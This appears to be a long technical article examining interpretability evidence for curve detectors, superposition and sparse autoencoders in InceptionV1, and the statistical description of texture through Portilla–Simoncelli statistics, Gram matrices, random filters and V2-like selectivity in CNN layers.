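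*Zoom In* lists seven arguments for curve detectors, but none of them compares InceptionV1 with an untrained copy of itself. This comparison mattered for AlexNet, where some untrained units also fitted the curvature model fairly well. An untrained unit is unlikely to pass all of the tests above, but the comparison would show how much evidence each test provides on its own.

The group also found similar units in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, and in networks trained to recognise places rather than objects. Olah and colleagues describe this evidence as anecdotal.

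### A curve detector written by hand

The remaining evidence comes from the weights. InceptionV1 already has simpler curve detectors in layer 3a, and the units in 3b combine them using 5×5 filters. The weights that link an early detector to a later one with the same orientation form the shape of the curve itself. An invented example for an arch looks like this:

```
 0  0  1  0  0
 0  1  0  1  0
 1  0  0  0  1
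 0  0  0  0  0
 0  0  0  0  0
```

Suppose an arch runs through the five marked positions and the early arch detector gives 1 at each, for a total of 5. An arch one row lower passes only through zeros and gives 0. The weights for the early detector of the opposite curve, the bowl, are −1 in the same five places, so a bowl that touches two of them gives −2. The later unit responds only when many short pieces of curve have the right orientation and lie in the right places. In the real network, small negative weights or zeros surround the positive ones, and the pattern rotates with the unit's preferred orientation, so understanding one detector largely explains the others.

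*Zoom In* calculates its 5×5 weights by multiplying the weights of two successive steps, ignoring the ReLU between them. This kind of shortcut misrepresents some InceptionV1 units, such as the boundary units described by Voss and colleagues, so an independent check is useful.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors. In their account, Gabor filters feed into short line fragments, these feed into lines and early curves, and those combine into the final curves. At each stage, the positive weights follow the tangent of the shape. One of the researchers used this account to build new curve detectors without looking at the original weights. According to Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the result covers hundreds of units over five layers, and a small Python program fills in the roughly 50,000 weights.

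The researchers then showed the same drawn curves to both sets of detectors. The responses of the hand-written units approximate those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. This visual comparison of response plots doesn't give a share of variance explained. Colour and texture also disturb the hand-written units more than the natural ones, which are mostly unaffected. The account therefore explains the tuning for shape better than the tolerance to colour and texture.

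Even so, this is a far more demanding test than fitting a formula to responses. A formula such as the APC model describes which curves excite a unit, whereas these weights compute the response from pixels, so they can be wrong at any of five stages. InceptionV1 may still classify photographs less accurately with the substitutes in place, despite their similar tuning on drawings, and the sensitivity to colour and texture is a reason to expect some loss. The idealised ConvNeXt filters also resembled the learned ones, but swapping them in without retraining sharply lowered accuracy.

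There is more direct evidence that the network depends on another unit, which detects right-facing heads with necks. Olah reports that removing it caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

### Units with several meanings

Curve detectors are unusually consistent in what they respond to. Unit 4e:55, deeper in the same network, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not a feature common to all three. The group calls such units polysemantic because they have several unrelated meanings. By 2020, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

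Polysemantic units are a serious problem for explanations based on weights. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

Olah and colleagues describe a unit in layer 4c that responds to cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs, instead of keeping it in one unit. They call this superposition and suggest that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

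Two units whose responses can be negative can represent three features, for example car as the pattern (1, 0), dog as (−0.5, 0.87) and cat as (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit reads a feature by multiplying the two responses by that feature's pattern and adding the products. If only a car is present, the car reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, leaving only the car reading. If a car and a dog are both present, the responses add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the car and dog readings both drop to 0.5. The scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together.

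In this example neither unit has a single meaning, but all three features are clear as patterns across the two units. Someone examining the units one at a time would miss them.

### Sparse autoencoders on the early layers

A sparse autoencoder looks for such patterns. It takes the responses x of a layer's units at one image position and rebuilds them as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where b is a constant, each d<sub>i</sub> is a pattern over the units, and f<sub>i</sub>(x) is the strength of that pattern, which is never negative. The training cost has the same form as in the sparse coding of image patches, with a penalty of weight λ that keeps most strengths at zero. The input consists of a layer's responses instead of pixels, though, and a learned formula computes the strengths in one step. Each pattern is called a feature, and there are usually several times as many features as units.

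Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. For layer 3b she used only the branch with 5×5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. She then tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves that the OpenAI group had used. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others filled several gaps by responding to curves at orientations that no single unit covered.

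The double curve units were natural candidates for superposition. Gorton found that one of them, 3b:359, contributes mainly to three features, two of which respond to one curve each while the third responds to both. She suspected that the third was an error of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the peak response of the double feature fell and those of the two single features rose. This fits her suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

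Other units could be decomposed in similar ways. Unit 44 of the second layer, which the OpenAI group could not classify, contributes to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A unit for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. To judge these features, Gorton sampled images at ten levels of response, because the top images alone can make a feature look more selective than it is. She presents the work as a very early report based on examples, and does not measure how often the splitting succeeds.

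When Gorton trained an autoencoder on all the branches of 3b together instead of a single branch, no feature belonged entirely to the 5×5 branch. The most specialised features had about 80% of their positive weight there and were disproportionately curve detectors. Many other features were spread across branches, so an autoencoder trained on one branch would miss part of them. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), also shows examples of superposition across layers, and calls for automated methods because nobody has yet described InceptionV1 as a whole.

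### One curve feature or many

Adding features to fill the gaps makes it unclear how many curve features there really are. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that there is one. In their view, the layer's responses move around a closed loop as a curve turns through 360°, and the separate detectors are slices of that loop.

A loop can look like a family of detectors. Represent the orientation θ by the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A unit that computes ReLU(cos θ − 0.7) is active only within about 46° of its preferred orientation. With 0.9 in place of 0.7, it is active only within about 26°, so covering the same circle takes more units, and their number can't be used to infer anything about the circle.

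Fel and colleagues changed the autoencoder so that it switches whole blocks of directions on or off instead of single ones. The values within an active block can vary freely. On artificial data made by adding up known loops, spheres and similar shapes, their blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. This test favours the method because the data fit its assumptions.

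In InceptionV1, one block with 16 dimensions stayed active for curves of every orientation. Fel and colleagues analysed its response to drawn curves as a sum of waves in orientation. The waves with one, two and three cycles per full turn account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. Because enough waves can describe any loop, they compared the result with a random baseline and report that it is far from random.

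The second wave may explain the "echoes" that the OpenAI group had earlier found in the two layers before 3b, where curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180°. The wave cos 2θ has the same value at θ and θ + 180°, so a unit that computes cos θ + 1.5 cos 2θ gets 2.5 at its preferred orientation, −1.5 at right angles to it and an echo of 0.5 on the opposite side. Fel and colleagues also state that units which respond equally to both directions read from this second wave. Finding the wave in the block makes that plausible but does not show that those units use it.

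They also conclude that the many curve features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder are a product of the method, not a property of the network. This is convincing for the autoencoder's features, whose number depends on its settings, but less so for the ten original units. InceptionV1 applies ReLU to each unit separately, so the next layer receives ten slices of the loop, however smooth the loop is.

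## Texture described by correlations between filter responses

Unlike a curve, a texture such as bark, gravel or knitted wool has no single shape to detect, so researchers describe it with statistics pooled across the image. They can test such a description by adjusting a noise image until its statistics match those of the original, then checking whether the result looks like the same texture.

### Testing a description by synthesis

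A program measures the chosen statistics on a photograph of a texture, then gradually changes the pixels of a random-noise image until its statistics match. People then compare the two images. Unlike feature visualisation, which maximises one unit's response, texture synthesis aims for particular values of many statistics at once.

A checkerboard and vertical stripes one pixel wide can both be made of black pixels (−1) and white pixels (+1). Half the pixels are white in each pattern, so both average 0. If the program matches only this average, it places equal numbers of black and white pixels at random, which looks like neither pattern. The average product of each pixel with its right-hand neighbour, and with the neighbour below it, distinguishes the two. Both products average −1 for the checkerboard, while for the stripes they average −1 and +1 respectively. A black-and-white image can only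 have the stripes' values if the colours alternate along every row and stay the same down every column, so matching these values forces the program to produce stripes.

The match shows that the three statistics together are enough to reproduce this pattern, but not that all three are needed. The average is unnecessary because alternating columns already make half of the pixels white. To find out whether a statistic is needed, a researcher has to remove it and rerun the synthesis. If the result gets worse, the remaining statistics cannot replace the missing one, but a different set might still reproduce the pattern.

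Portilla and Simoncelli (2000) argue in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* that a failed synthesis is much stronger evidence than a successful one. If an image has the right statistics and still looks wrong, the list of statistics is almost certainly incomplete. A success shows only that one of the many images with these statistics looks right, so a description has to succeed on a large and varied collection of textures. They consider it a weaker test to use the statistics to sort photographs into the classes that people see, because two photographs with identical statistics but different appearances would hardly ever turn up in an ordinary collection, whereas synthesis can create such a pair.

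In 1973, before this method existed, Julesz and his colleagues proposed that textures look alike at a glance if they have the same statistics for pairs of pixels. Five years later, they disproved this with hand-built textures that share all statistics for pairs, and even triples, of pixels but are easy to tell apart.

### The Portilla–Simoncelli statistics

Portilla and Simoncelli measure statistics on filter responses as well as on pixels. Their filter bank, the steerable pyramid, has filters resembling Gabor functions at four orientations and four scales. It also produces one image with the finest detail and one with the coarsest, for a total of 18 filtered images.

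Oriented filters come in pairs, in which one filter responds best to lines and the other to edges. The two responses form a complex number. Its magnitude measures the contrast at the pair's orientation and scale, and its phase distinguishes lines from edges.

| Group | What it measures | Number of statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal statistics | Range and distribution of brightness in the image and in blurred copies | 17 |
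| Raw correlations | Average products of values at nearby positions in blurred copies | 125 |
| Magnitude correlations | Average products of magnitudes at nearby positions, orientations and scales | 472 |
| Phase statistics | How phases at one scale relate to those at the next | 96 |

The total is 710 statistics for a greyscale image of any size. Raw correlations capture repetition, such as the spacing of bricks. When Portilla and Simoncelli removed them, periodic textures came out wrong. Without magnitude correlations, spots of high contrast no longer lined up along edges, and without phase statistics, surfaces lost their shadows and looked flatter. For each group of statistics, they found at least one texture that failed without it, but they note that many textures need far fewer than 710.

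The phase statistics work as follows. At the centre of a white line, the phase is 0° at every scale, and at an edge it is 90° or −90°, depending on which side is brighter. Call this value φ₀. At a distance d, the phase of a coarse filter is φ₀ + ωd, where ω is its frequency. The next finer filter has twice the frequency, so its phase is φ₀ + 2ωd. Doubling the coarse phase and subtracting the fine one gives

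$$2(\varphi_0+\omega d)-(\varphi_0+2\omega d)=\varphi_0,$$

which is the same at every distance, so it survives averaging over the region. But averaging also causes a failure. In a texture of polygons in random shades of grey, edges at +90° and −90° are equally common and cancel out. The synthesised image then has bright or dark lines where the original has steps in brightness.

In other failures, straight bars at many angles turned into curved segments and most ellipses into open curves. Portilla and Simoncelli had built their list by adding a statistic whenever a group of textures failed, so it reflects the textures they happened to try. They warn that another set of statistics might do as well or better. Okada and Motoyoshi (2021) propose a shorter description in *Human Texture Vision as Multi-Order Spectral Analysis*. When they kept only two spectra of a texture, one of its brightness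 and one of its filter energy, and randomised the phases, the result looked similar to the original. They regard the two spectra as the frequency version of the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics, so their description condenses the older list.

Portilla and Simoncelli judged their images informally by eye, but later studies tested observers. *Textures vs Non-Textures* reports a correlation of 0.92, across images, between how often people called an image a texture and how often they found its Portilla–Simoncelli version sufficiently similar to the original. The statistics therefore work mainly for images that people consider textures. In *Invariant texture perception is harder with synthetic textures*, 13 participants matched textures photographed under different lighting, and they found this harder with synthetic versions. So statistics that reproduce a texture's appearance in one photograph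 may omit something that people use to recognise it in another.

### Gram matrices of a trained network

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) replaced the designed filters with a trained network in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*. They used VGG-19, trained on ImageNet, and a single kind of statistic. Let F<sub>ik</sub> be the response of unit i at position k in a layer. The layer's Gram matrix has the entries

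$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

An entry is large if units i and j respond strongly at the same places. Gatys and colleagues call the entries correlations, although the formula, unlike an ordinary correlation, does not subtract each unit's average response.

Here are three invented pairs of 2×2 output maps:

```
          Image A     Image B     Image C
Unit 1     3  0        0  1        3  0
           1  0        0  3        1  0

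Unit 2     2  0        1  0        0  2
           0  1        0  2        1  0
```

For image A, G₁₁ = 9 + 1 = 10, G₂₂ = 4 + 1 = 5 and G₁₂ = 3×2 = 6. In image B, the same pairs of responses occur at different positions, so the Gram matrix is identical. Image C has the same first map as A, but the second unit's responses have moved. G₁₁ and G₂₂ do not change, while G₁₂ falls to 1 because the strong responses no longer coincide. The Gram matrix therefore discards the positions of features but records which ones occur together.

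To synthesise a texture, the program starts from noise and reduces the difference between its Gram matrix Ĝ and the photograph's. For a layer with N units and M positions, this difference is

$$E=\frac{1}{4N^2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G_{ij}-\hat G_{ij}\right)^2.$$

E is 0 between images A and B. Between A and C it is 50/256, or about 0.2, because the two off-diagonal entries each differ by 5. The program adds up E over the chosen layers and computes how each pixel affects the total.

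The correlations keep some information about position. Neighbouring responses come from overlapping patches of the image, so the responses in a map can't be rearranged freely and still come from a real picture. Gatys and colleagues also noticed that a yellow box near the bottom left of one photograph reappeared near the bottom left of the synthesised images. Some of VGG's units respond only along the image's borders, perhaps because the network surrounds each map with zeros, and the products of their responses with those of other units depend on what lies near the border.

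The quality of the textures depends on which layers are used. With only the lowest layer, the images looked much like noise with the same spectrum as the original. With all layers up to the fourth pooling layer, the generated natural textures were almost indistinguishable from the originals, but the method sometimes failed on very regular structures such as brick walls. It was later used for style transfer, which gives one picture the texture of another.

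The full model matches about 852,000 numbers, far more than are needed. Using only five layers reduces this to about 177,000 with hardly any loss of quality. Then reducing each layer's responses to their 64 principal components leaves about 10,000, and the textures still look good. Matching only 1,024 numbers, the average responses of the units in five layers, still produced what Gatys and colleagues call interesting textures.

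Gram matrices can produce convincing textures without grouping textures as people do. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices for 12 trained networks on the 5,640 images of the Describable Textures Dataset, which people had sorted into 47 categories such as "striped" and "bumpy". They then used a clustering program to divide the images into 47 groups by the similarity of their Gram matrices. At best, the groups contained about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information needed to identify the human category, so knowing an image's group narrowed the 47 categories to the equivalent of about seven.

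This could be partly due to the simple distance measure the program used, or to the labels, since one image can be both striped and woven. De Paolis and colleagues also found no relation between this score and how well a network models the brain. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so their result is evidence against a strong link but can't exclude a moderate one.

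### GramStatTexNet and its named correlations

A Gram matrix from VGG is hard to interpret because each entry correlates the responses of two learned units, most of which have no reliable description. DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *GramStatTexNet* by computing a Gram matrix on filters like those of Portilla and Simoncelli. These filters are defined by a formula rather than learned, so every entry has a known meaning.

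The model uses six scales, four orientations and three colour channels. It takes three measurements from each filter pair: the real part (the line response), the imaginary part (the edge response) and the magnitude. That gives 6×4×3×3 = 216 oriented images, which DuTell and colleagues call sub-bands. Three images of the finest detail and 21 blurred images without orientation bring the total to 240. The matrix of correlations between these images is symmetric, so it has 240×241/2 = 28,920 distinct entries. Adding nine statistics of the pixel values gives 28,929 numbers. Adjusting a noise image until it matches these numbers turns it into a texture.

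DuTell and colleagues sort the entries into 14 families according to which properties the two images share. For example, vertical red magnitudes at two scales differ only in scale. They call a family "structured" if at most one property varies, as in most of the classical statistics.

| Families | Number of statistics |
|---|---|
| **Structured** | |
| Pixel values, finest detail and blurred images (three families) | 246 |
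| Pairs of sub-bands that differ only in orientation | 324 |
| Pairs that differ only in colour | 432 |
| Pairs that differ only in scale | 540 |
| Pairs that differ only in type of measurement (three families) | 216 |
| **Unstructured** | |
| Unoriented images paired with sub-bands | 5,247 |
| Same type of measurement, several other differences (three families) | 6,588 |
| Different type of measurement and at least one other difference | 15,336 |

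The structured families add up to 1,758 statistics. The count for colour seems to include each sub-band's product with itself, because only 216 pairs differ in colour alone.

### Comparisons on the Describable Textures images

DuTell and colleagues synthesised 141 images, three from each category of the Describable Textures Dataset, and compared them with the originals on nine automatic similarity measures. The table shows the number of the 47 categories in which GramStatTexNet scored better than each competing model.

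| Measure | Better than Portilla–Simoncelli | Better than Gatys |
|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 46 | 0 |
| LPIPS | 45 | 9 |
| DreamSim | 42 | 9 |
| FSIM | 30 | 45 |
| SSIM | 30 | 46 |
| VIF | 38 | 44 |
| GMSD | 37 | 41 |
| HaarPSI | 40 | 42 |
| Power spectrum | 35 | 32 |

The first three measures compare images through the responses of trained networks. DISTS and LPIPS use VGG's features, which the Gatys method matches directly, and this partly explains its success on them. But most of the measures on which GramStatTexNet beats it are also poorly suited to judging texture synthesis. SSIM, FSIM, VIF, GMSD and HaarPSI compare the two images place by place, although a good synthesis should have its stripes or pebbles in new places. On a subset of 11 textures, the average SSIM was 0.12 for GramStatTexNet and 0.05 for Gatys, both far below the score of 1 for identical images.

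The power-spectrum measure is fairer in that it ignores position, and GramStatTexNet does better on it in 32 categories. However, GramStatTexNet directly matches the energy in each band, which is a coarse version of the same spectrum. DuTell and colleagues conclude that the two methods are equal in quality, but they rely on measures that disagree, and the study includes no human judgements.

GramStatTexNet's advantage over Portilla–Simoncelli seems clearer, but part of it may come from how it handles the image's borders. Portilla and Simoncelli treat a texture as a tile whose opposite edges join. For the comparisons above, DuTell and colleagues used a version of GramStatTexNet that pads the image with zeros, but they also have one that wraps it as Portilla and Simoncelli do. On the 11 textures, the average DISTS distance (lower is better) was 0.29 for the padded version, 0.34 for the wrapped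 one and 0.36 for Portilla–Simoncelli. So most of the gain on this measure disappears when both methods wrap the image.

GramStatTexNet uses about 30 times fewer statistics than the full Gatys model and about six times fewer than the version with 177,000, but more than the version with about 10,000. The named correlations also have the advantage that one can say what each of them measures, whereas a principal component of VGG's responses is no easier to describe than the units it combines.

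### Removing families and keeping them alone

The names let researchers ask which families of correlations matter. DuTell and colleagues synthesised textures with one family removed or with only one family included, and judged the results by eye.

No family of statistics was sufficient alone, and even the largest, with 15,336 statistics, gave visibly degraded textures. All the structured families together preserved only the coarse identity of a texture. Yet removing a single family usually changed little, even when it was the largest. The exception was the family that pairs unoriented images with sub-bands. Removing it visibly disrupted the result, perhaps because no other family links broad areas of light, dark and colour to the oriented detail within them.

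The two experiments are consistent if the statistics are highly redundant. The remaining families would then constrain the image in much the same way after one is removed, so the lack of harm does not show that the removed family is uninformative. The average brightness in the stripe example poses the same difficulty.

DuTell and colleagues conclude that the classical statistics capture only a fraction of the statistics needed for synthesis. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that single-property pairs at the same position are not enough. The 1,758 structured statistics omit the products between neighbouring positions and the doubled-phase statistics that are in the Portilla–Simoncelli set. That original set of 710 statistics reproduced many textures well.

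To rank individual statistics, the researchers trained one layer to compress all 28,929 into 100 numbers, so that crops from the same texture ended up close together and crops from different textures far apart. They treated the statistics with the largest weights as the most important. Textures synthesized from the top 5,000 were acceptable, and those from the lowest-ranked statistics were extremely poor. But 5,000 statistics picked at random did better than the top 5,000, and in some cases 1,000 random ones were enough.

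The ranking favors statistics that tell textures apart, whereas synthesis needs statistics that cover every aspect of a texture's appearance, including those that most textures share. A random choice of statistics covers these aspects more evenly. About 53% of a random set comes from the largest family, in which the paired filters differ in several properties. A random 1,000 can sometimes succeed where the 1,758 structured statistics do not, which supports DuTell and colleagues' view that such mixed pairs matter.

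### Textures from random filters

As a baseline, Gatys and colleagues also tried to synthesise a texture from a VGG network with random weights. They failed and concluded that learned filters are crucial. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), a group that included Gatys and Bethge, reached a different conclusion in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*.

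They used a single convolutional layer with random weights, followed by ReLU, and matched its Gram matrix. In one version, all filters were 11×11 pixels. Another had 128 filters at each of eight sizes from 3×3 to 55×55, or 1,024 in total. They compared these filters with waves of fixed frequencies and with filters derived from photographs by clustering or principal component analysis. The random filters performed as well as or better than the filters derived from photographs, and the version with eight sizes often rivalled VGG. It did especially well on grids and brick walls, where VGG had trouble.

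They suspect that the earlier failure came from the optimisation. The program that adjusts the pixels stops when its progress seems too small, so they multiplied the quantity it minimises by 10 million to keep it going. For some regular textures, the images from random filters matched VGG's Gram matrices more closely than images that the program had optimised for VGG, so the program must have stopped short of the best solution for VGG. A poor image is therefore strong evidence that the statistics are missing something only if the program has really matched them.

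In a separate test without synthesis, they cut ten patches from each of ten textures and compared the patches' Gram matrices. With random filters, the matrices were closer together for patches of the same texture than for patches of different textures, about as clearly as with VGG. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2017) reported in *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* that generating good textures does not require several layers, pooling or trained filters.

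DuTell and colleagues tested the random filters in their own comparison. These are average scores for the 11 textures, and lower is better on all four measures:

| Method | Statistics | DISTS | LPIPS | DreamSim | Power spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatys and colleagues | about 852,000 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 2.05 |
| Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues (random filters) | 524,800 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 1.57 |
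| GramStatTexNet, padded | 28,929 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 1.88 |
| Portilla and Simoncelli | about 8,400 (colour version) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 1.83 |

The trained network is clearly ahead of the random filters only on DISTS, one of the two measures that use VGG's own features.

*On Random Weights for Texture Generation in One Layer Neural Networks* (2016) gives a theoretical explanation for the case of one layer without ReLU, where random and trained weights produce the same type of image. A little algebra shows why. Write each patch of the image as a list p<sub>k</sub> of pixel values and each filter as a row of a matrix W. The responses at position k are then Wp<sub>k</sub>, and the Gram matrix is

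$$G=\sum_k (Wp_k)(Wp_k)^T=W\Big(\sum_k p_kp_k^T\Big)W^T=WCW^T.$$

C depends only on the image and contains the products of all pairs of pixels within a patch. An 11×11 colour patch has 363 values, so with 363 random filters W is almost certainly invertible and G determines C. The same holds for 363 trained filters if none is a linear combination of the others. Exactly matching the Gram matrix of the random filters therefore imposes the same condition on the image as exactly matching that of the trained filters.

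Julesz's counterexamples show that products of pixel pairs are not enough to describe every texture. ReLU adds information beyond these products, so the equivalence is no longer exact. But the algebra shows that a Gram matrix can contain a lot of information about an image whatever the filters are, as long as they are many and varied.

Having many statistics also makes it easier to reproduce a texture. A colour image of 256×256 pixels contains 196,608 values, fewer than the 524,800 statistics of the random model or the 852,000 of the full Gatys model, so the original photograph may be the only image that matches them all. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues found that the program reproduced the original exactly in some deeper random networks, and that samples from their single-layer model varied less than VGG's. An exact copy doesn't show that the program captured the texture in general.

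For this reason, researchers sometimes deliberately limit how closely a generated texture matches the original. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026), the program runs for 30,000 steps, a number chosen to keep the textures recognisable without making them too similar to the originals. GramStatTexNet's results depend on image size in the same way. On six test textures, its LPIPS distance was 0.32 for 64×64-pixel images, which have fewer values than the model has statistics, and 0.60 for 512×512-pixel images.

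A good texture synthesised from VGG is weak evidence about what VGG learned in training, because an untrained layer can do much the same. In a test that depends less on how the images look, Gatys and colleagues trained a simple classifier to name the object in a photograph from the Gram matrix of VGG's last pooling layer. Its top-5 accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 88.6% for the complete network, so objects remain identifiable from correlations that discard position. Running the same classifier on a VGG with random weights would show how much of that information came from training.

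## Which layers of a network respond to texture

Texture synthesis with Gram matrices uses all of a layer's units together and can produce good textures even with random filters, so it does not show the depth at which units begin to respond to texture. Researchers have instead compared responses to textures with responses to noise that has the same frequency content, compared the areas where a unit is active with areas that people have labelled, and checked whether a layer groups textures as people do. Each of these three methods defines texture differently, so their results can seem to conflict even when they are compatible.

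### Textures against matched noise

V1 and V2 are the first two areas of the visual cortex. V1 neurons are tuned to orientation and spatial frequency, but no simple property reliably distinguished V2 neurons from them. In *A functional and perceptual signature of the second visual area in primates*, Freeman, Ziemba and colleagues (2013) distinguished V2 from V1 by comparing responses to synthetic textures, which match the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics of photographs, with responses to noise. They made the noise by breaking a texture into sine waves and randomising the phase of each wave while keeping its strength. The noise has the same orientations and spatial frequencies as the texture, but no lines or contours.

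*Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* reports that, on average, V1 neurons fire equally for naturalistic textures and spectrally matched noise, while V2 neurons fire more for the textures. Freeman and colleagues found that the strength of V2's response to a type of texture predicted how well people detected its natural structure, but V1's response did not.

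The modulation index expresses the difference as one number. For average responses r<sub>tex</sub> to textures and r<sub>noise</sub> to noise,

$$M=\frac{r_{\text{tex}}-r_{\text{noise}}}{r_{\text{tex}}+r_{\text{noise}}}.$$

A neuron that fires 14 times for textures and 11 times for noise has an index of 3/25 = 0.12, which is about the average in V2. The average in V1 is about 0.

A linear filter would be expected to have an index near 0, because its average squared response depends only on the strengths of the waves, which the noise shares with the texture. The index is calculated from the average response, however, which can still differ. Suppose a filter's responses at four positions are 4, 0, 0, 0 for a texture, where a contour crosses one position, and 2, 2, 2, 2 for the noise. The average square is 4 in both cases, but the average response is 1 for the texture and 2 for the noise, so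 the index is −0.33.

A second-layer unit might add the responses of two such filters, subtract 3 and apply ReLU. If both filters respond to the contour at the same position, the unit gives 5, 0, 0, 0 for the texture and 1, 1, 1, 1 for the noise. The averages are 1.25 and 1, so the index is 0.25/2.25 = 0.11. A unit can therefore become selective for texture by detecting which first-layer responses coincide. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* supports this idea, because model V2 cells that took weighted sums of V1 inputs also preferred textures to noise. Their index was higher than Freeman and colleagues measured, possibly because the newer study used 97 types of texture instead of 15.

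### Network layers that behave like V2

Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018) repeated the experiment on AlexNet in *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures*. They used 225 textures, synthesised from 15 photographs, and 225 matching noise images. Because the images were grey, they tested only the half of AlexNet's early units that respond to orientation rather than colour. They also shrank the images so that a Conv2 receptive field covered roughly as much of a texture as a V2 receptive field does. The monkey study had recorded from 103 V2 neurons, so they averaged the index over 103 randomly chosen units and repeated this 10,000 times.

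| System | First layer or area | Second layer or area |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey cortex (V1 and V2) | about 0.00 | about 0.12 |
| AlexNet, trained | −0.04 | 0.18 |
| AlexNet, random weights in Conv2 only | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| AlexNet, random weights in both layers | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| HMAX | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Scattering transform | −0.14 | 0.05 |

In trained AlexNet, texture selectivity appears at the second layer, as it does in the cortex. It almost vanishes when both layers have random weights, so most of it comes from training. HMAX is an older model of the visual cortex whose second layer compares the image with patches stored from photographs. HMAX and the scattering transform, which uses fixed wavelets, also have two layers of processing but are less selective than AlexNet. This suggests that stacking layers is not enough to produce the same selectivity, but the models also differ in pooling,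 size and number of units.

AlexNet prefers textures more strongly than cortical area V2 does and ranks the 15 textures in a different order. Its units also respond less consistently than cortical neurons to different samples of the same texture. The ratio of variance between textures to variance between samples of one texture was 0.18 in its first layer and 0.29 in its second, compared with 0.40 in V1 and 0.63 in V2.

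Laskar and colleagues searched each layer for 103 units whose average index matched V2's on each of the 15 textures. They measured the error as the square root of the sum of the 15 squared differences.

| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| VGG-16 (after each pooling step) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

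An error of 0.22 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.06 per texture, half of V2's average index. With random weights in both layers, the error for AlexNet's second layer rose to 0.52. It stayed high when Laskar and colleagues used as many as four random layers, but was much closer to the trained network's error when they randomised only Conv2. Trained first-layer filters therefore contribute substantially to the match, perhaps because they are tuned to the frequencies and orientations common in photographs.

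In VGG-16, the large improvement comes one stage later than in AlexNet. VGG-16 units cover 16×16 pixels after the second pooling step and 44×44 after the third, while AlexNet units cover 39×39 in the second layer. Texture selectivity may therefore depend on how much of the image a unit covers as well as on how many layers come before it.

These errors come from images that were not used to choose the units, but those images were new samples of the same 15 textures. The test therefore does not show whether the chosen units would match V2 on other textures. The search also selects the units that most resemble V2, so a low error in a deep layer does not mean that the layer's average unit is like a V2 neuron.

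In the monkey, selectivity for texture continues to increase after V2. Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, measured selectivity as the difference between the average responses to textures and noise, divided by the spread of the responses. They obtained −0.07 in V1, 0.15 in V2 and 0.50 in V4. These values depend on the images. The gap between V2 and V4 was smaller in their earlier recordings, which used 35 textures instead of five, at a finer scale. Contrast affected V2 more than texture did, so a low-contrast texture excited V2 less than high-contrast noise. Laskar and colleagues gave all their images the same contrast, so differences in contrast could not distort their comparison.

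### Overlap with labelled textures

The modulation index measures how much more strongly a unit responds to textures in general than to noise. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead tried to name what each unit detects. They combined several sets of labelled photographs into one called Broden, whose labels cover scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. The 47 texture labels, such as "banded" and "grid", come from the Describable Textures Dataset.

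For each unit, they find the level that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. They enlarge the unit's output map to the size of the image and mark every place above that level as active. For each label c, they compare the active area M with the labelled area L, adding up over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L_c|}{\sum|M\cup L_c|}$$

A unit's score for a label is the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the unit is active and the label applies, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. Suppose the images labelled "grid" contain 1,000 positions and a unit is active at 200 positions, 100 of them in these images. The score is 100/(1000 + 200 − 100), or 0.09. A unit counts as a detector if its best label scores above 0.04, so this unit would count even though it covers only a tenth of the labelled area. Changing the threshold changed the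 number of detectors but not how networks ranked.

A low threshold is reasonable for textures because Broden labels them for whole images. A unit that responds to the lines of a grid, but not to the gaps between them, can never cover the whole image. A more serious weakness is that the score for a texture label uses only images that have a texture label, so a "grid" unit's score does not fall if the unit also responds to windows in street scenes.

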